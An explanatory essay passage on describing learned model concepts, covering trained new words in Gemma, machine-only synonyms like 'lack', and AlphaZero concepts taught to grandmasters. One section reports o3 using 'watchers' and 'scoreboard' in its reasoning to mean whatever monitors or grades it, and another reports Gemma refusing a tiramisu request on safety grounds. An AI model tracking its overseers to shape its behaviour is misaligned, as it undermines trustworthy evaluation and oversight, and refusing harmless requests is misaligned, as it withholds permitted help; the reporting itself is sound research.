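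Gemma and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, produced the long descriptions. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into a single instruction. Gemma's answers often displayed the behavior they were supposed to describe. Its answers about the "like" concept, for instance, used "like" constantly, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this pattern. If so, Gemini was partly doing what an ordinary labeling model does, finding patterns in text.

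A description can also pass the plug-in test while giving a reader the wrong idea. The researchers created the training answers for the wrong-answer concept by asking a model for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Gemini's description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters, cut its answers short and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, higher than the trained word, because the judge rated only how well the answers fitted the concept of a wrong answer. Random characters are not a correct answer, but a person reading this description would be unlikely to expect factual errors. Comparing the answers on other measures, such as length and spelling, would have exposed the difference.

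All seven concepts were human concepts, and the training answers came from English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible," so a good English description of each already existed. The 83% measures how well the two models could recover such a description, which doesn't show how they would do with a concept that nobody had described. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* also leaves open whether models can describe concepts that are less obvious from word choice.

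A new word is most useful if it works in combination with others, and these words did so only partly. When the researchers trained them with a single phrasing, prompts that combined two of the words closed 52% of the gap. Training with more varied phrasings raised this to 76%.

Training a new word may be unnecessary if the model is strong enough. Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt and asked the model to infer what a made-up word meant. Across five of the concepts, this closed 46% of the gap for Gemma but 96% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

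### A wrong word that worked

Research on what models say about new words began when Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers, asked Gemma for ten synonyms, and got what looked like a mistake. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", invented a pronunciation, and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among the synonyms.

The researchers tried "lack" anyway, asking Gemma for "a lack answer". Its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap. Its recipe for tiramisu named three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." With Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the trained embedding, the word cut the median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

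Not every odd word has this effect, since asking Gemma for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8. "Lack" also captured a terse tone that, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Gemma doesn't use when someone explicitly asks for a single-sentence answer.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. The "machine-only" part is less certain than the effect, because they relied on their own judgment that the word looked wrong and don't report trying the prompt on people. People might also give a bare answer to such an odd request. Google developed both models, so similar training data might explain why the word worked on both.

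"Lack" looks wrong to people but gets the model to do roughly the right thing, which makes it the reverse of a nearest-concept label. The word has a different meaning for the model than it does for people. A researcher who judged labels by how sensible they sounded would keep the misleading "sarcasm" from the earlier example and reject "lack".

"Lack" would pass the plug-in test, but a misleading label like "sarcasm" might pass too, because the model is the one reading it. If a model used "sarcasm" for its own, slightly different category, plugging the word back in would reproduce that category perfectly, but a person who read the label would still misunderstand it. Researchers have to test a description on people to find out what it conveys to them.

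### Ordinary words with new meanings

Models can also start using familiar words in unusual senses without being trained to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the reasoning that the company's o3 model wrote during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it rather than to anything in its task.

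The researchers had to read a great deal of reasoning by hand to find these uses. Stray words like "disclaim" and "overshadows", which sometimes fill the model's more garbled reasoning, are much easier to notice. The model also used "Redwood", probably from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for many things related to evaluation, deception or alignment. In five of the tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

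A reader could learn a word's unusual meaning from examples if that meaning stayed the same, as historians learned the vocabulary of phlogiston chemistry. But The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Schoen, describes words whose meanings change with context and never stabilize, so a glossary written for one transcript might mislead someone reading the next.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this kind of language. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that writes "brain fart" in its reasoning when it detects an error and "nailed it" when it praises itself. Both are ordinary human slang, which the researchers think the model picked up from internet forums. The evidence on OpenAI's later models is limited. A forum post, *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, notes that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max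 still contained odd words like "marinade" and "illusions", and suggests that these models may share a base model with o3.

The meanings that Schoen and Nitishinskaya could identify were familiar, such as a monitor or a grader, so this is evidence of strange names for ordinary concepts, not of alien concepts. But a verbalizer that started as a copy of such a model might write "scoreboard" with the same unusual meaning, and a reader would think it meant an actual scoreboard.

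### A concept that a machine defined

To go beyond human concepts, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "likely" answers, which are answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. They used Gemini's probabilities to sort the training examples. The concept can be defined in English, so it isn't strictly alien, but the definition doesn't help a person recognize a likely answer.

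They trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. When they put five examples of likely answers in the prompt instead, Gemma succeeded 28% of the time. With the new word it succeeded 67% of the time. The results for the other words help show what "likely" had come to mean:

| What the prompt asked for | Likely answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
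| Likely, from five examples | 28% | 47% |
| Likely, with the new word | 67% | 63% |
| Short, with the new word | 72% | 74% |
| Numerical, with the new word | 10% | 5% |
| Numerical and likely, with both new words | 24% | 4% |

Asking for short answers produced likely ones slightly more often than asking for likely answers did, so it would be tempting to label "likely" with the nearest familiar concept, "short". The bottom two rows are the best evidence that the new word meant more than "short". When the researchers asked for numerical answers and added "likely", the share of likely answers rose from 10% to 24%, while the share of short ones hardly changed. But the share of numerical answers fell from 97% to 77%, so part of the increase may have come from Gemma using fewer numbers.

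There is no evidence that anyone understood the concept better afterward. Hewitt and colleagues published descriptions based on what Gemma wrote about the seven human concepts, but none for "likely", and they didn't test whether people could learn to pick the more probable of two answers. People could use the word to request something they couldn't recognize. They acknowledge in their position paper that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean we understand it.

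An older experiment in the position paper did teach people something. The researchers had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word on the ones it rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were in fact often among the answers Gemma rated lowest. The word had a fairly weak effect, since "extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2. People learned that Gemma tends to give refusals low ratings, which they could already say in English.

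### How AlphaZero's ideas were found and taught

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to ideas people already have. They instead taught grandmasters using only example positions and AlphaZero's solutions.

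The probes that Lomasov and colleagues trained on another chess model could look only for concepts that experts had labeled. Schut and colleagues searched without labels. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so they compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along a worse one. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

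where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the worse one. A direction that meets this condition may stand for something that AlphaZero's plan is trying to increase. For plans that try to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to use only a few of the activation's numbers.

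They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
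- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and then from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter was important because AlphaZero also has many ordinary chess concepts, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had shown. But the filter measures whether a pattern occurs in human games, not whether people could already think of it. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so some of the concepts may be unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas.

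The four grandmasters first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers never told them which puzzles belonged to the same concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
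| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

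The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. The participants may have learned only to expect counterintuitive moves, which would help with any puzzle taken from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players this strong already look for such moves routinely.

The researchers did run the comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved more after training on a concept's positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But training on a concept also improved its play in random positions, so some of what it learned was general. Some of what the grandmasters learned may have been general too.

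### Did they learn the concept or something close to it?

Someone who learns from examples may also settle on the nearest familiar idea. Two puzzles from the study show how easily this could happen. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing.

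In the other puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four. But Schut and colleagues say it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero. They summarize the concept partly in terms of familiar chess ideas, better-placed pieces and the opponent's weaknesses, and warn that this summary may not fully capture it.

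The grandmaster could have learned something like "improve a piece quietly before sacrificing", which might give the right move in many of the puzzles. This is Goodman's problem again, since four examples fit many different ideas. But a player, unlike an explainer, can learn to find the right move without putting the idea into words. In Kuhn's terms, the grandmaster could have learned AlphaZero's language without being able to translate it. We can't tell from the scores whether the grandmaster learned AlphaZero's concept or a different idea that often gives the same move.

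An ordinary transfer test, in which people apply what they learned to new cases, may not show it either. The feature described earlier is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, 80 of them sarcastic, and inactive on 10 other sarcastic texts. Someone who studied examples of it and settled on "sarcasm" would score about 18 out of 20 on average if tested on ten random texts that activate the feature and ten that don't. But they would be wrong on all 30 texts where the feature doesn't match sarcasm.

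In a better chess experiment, therefore, the grandmasters would finish the lessons by writing down the idea they thought they had learned. The researchers would then choose new positions where that idea and AlphaZero's concept recommend different moves. They could use AlphaZero's activations to find these positions without understanding the concept themselves. They should also include positions that look similar but don't involve the concept. Every puzzle in the original study did involve it, so a player who applied the idea everywhere would not have scored any lower.

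The researchers could test each grandmaster on every concept after teaching them only some. A larger gain on the taught concepts would count against the explanation that the grandmasters had become better at spotting strange moves in general. As a plug-in test for people, the researchers could also give the idea in writing to an equally strong player who hadn't seen the examples. If that player did just as well on the difficult positions as the taught player, the words were enough, but if the taught player did better, the examples had conveyed something the words left out.

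These experiments would be easier with a language model's features than with chess. Very few people play chess well enough to learn from AlphaZero at this level, but many could learn to sort texts by whether they activate a feature. But the skill would be harder to pass on than a label. An auditor who had learned to recognize a nameless concept could coin a word for it, but readers of the audit would also have to study the examples to understand the word.
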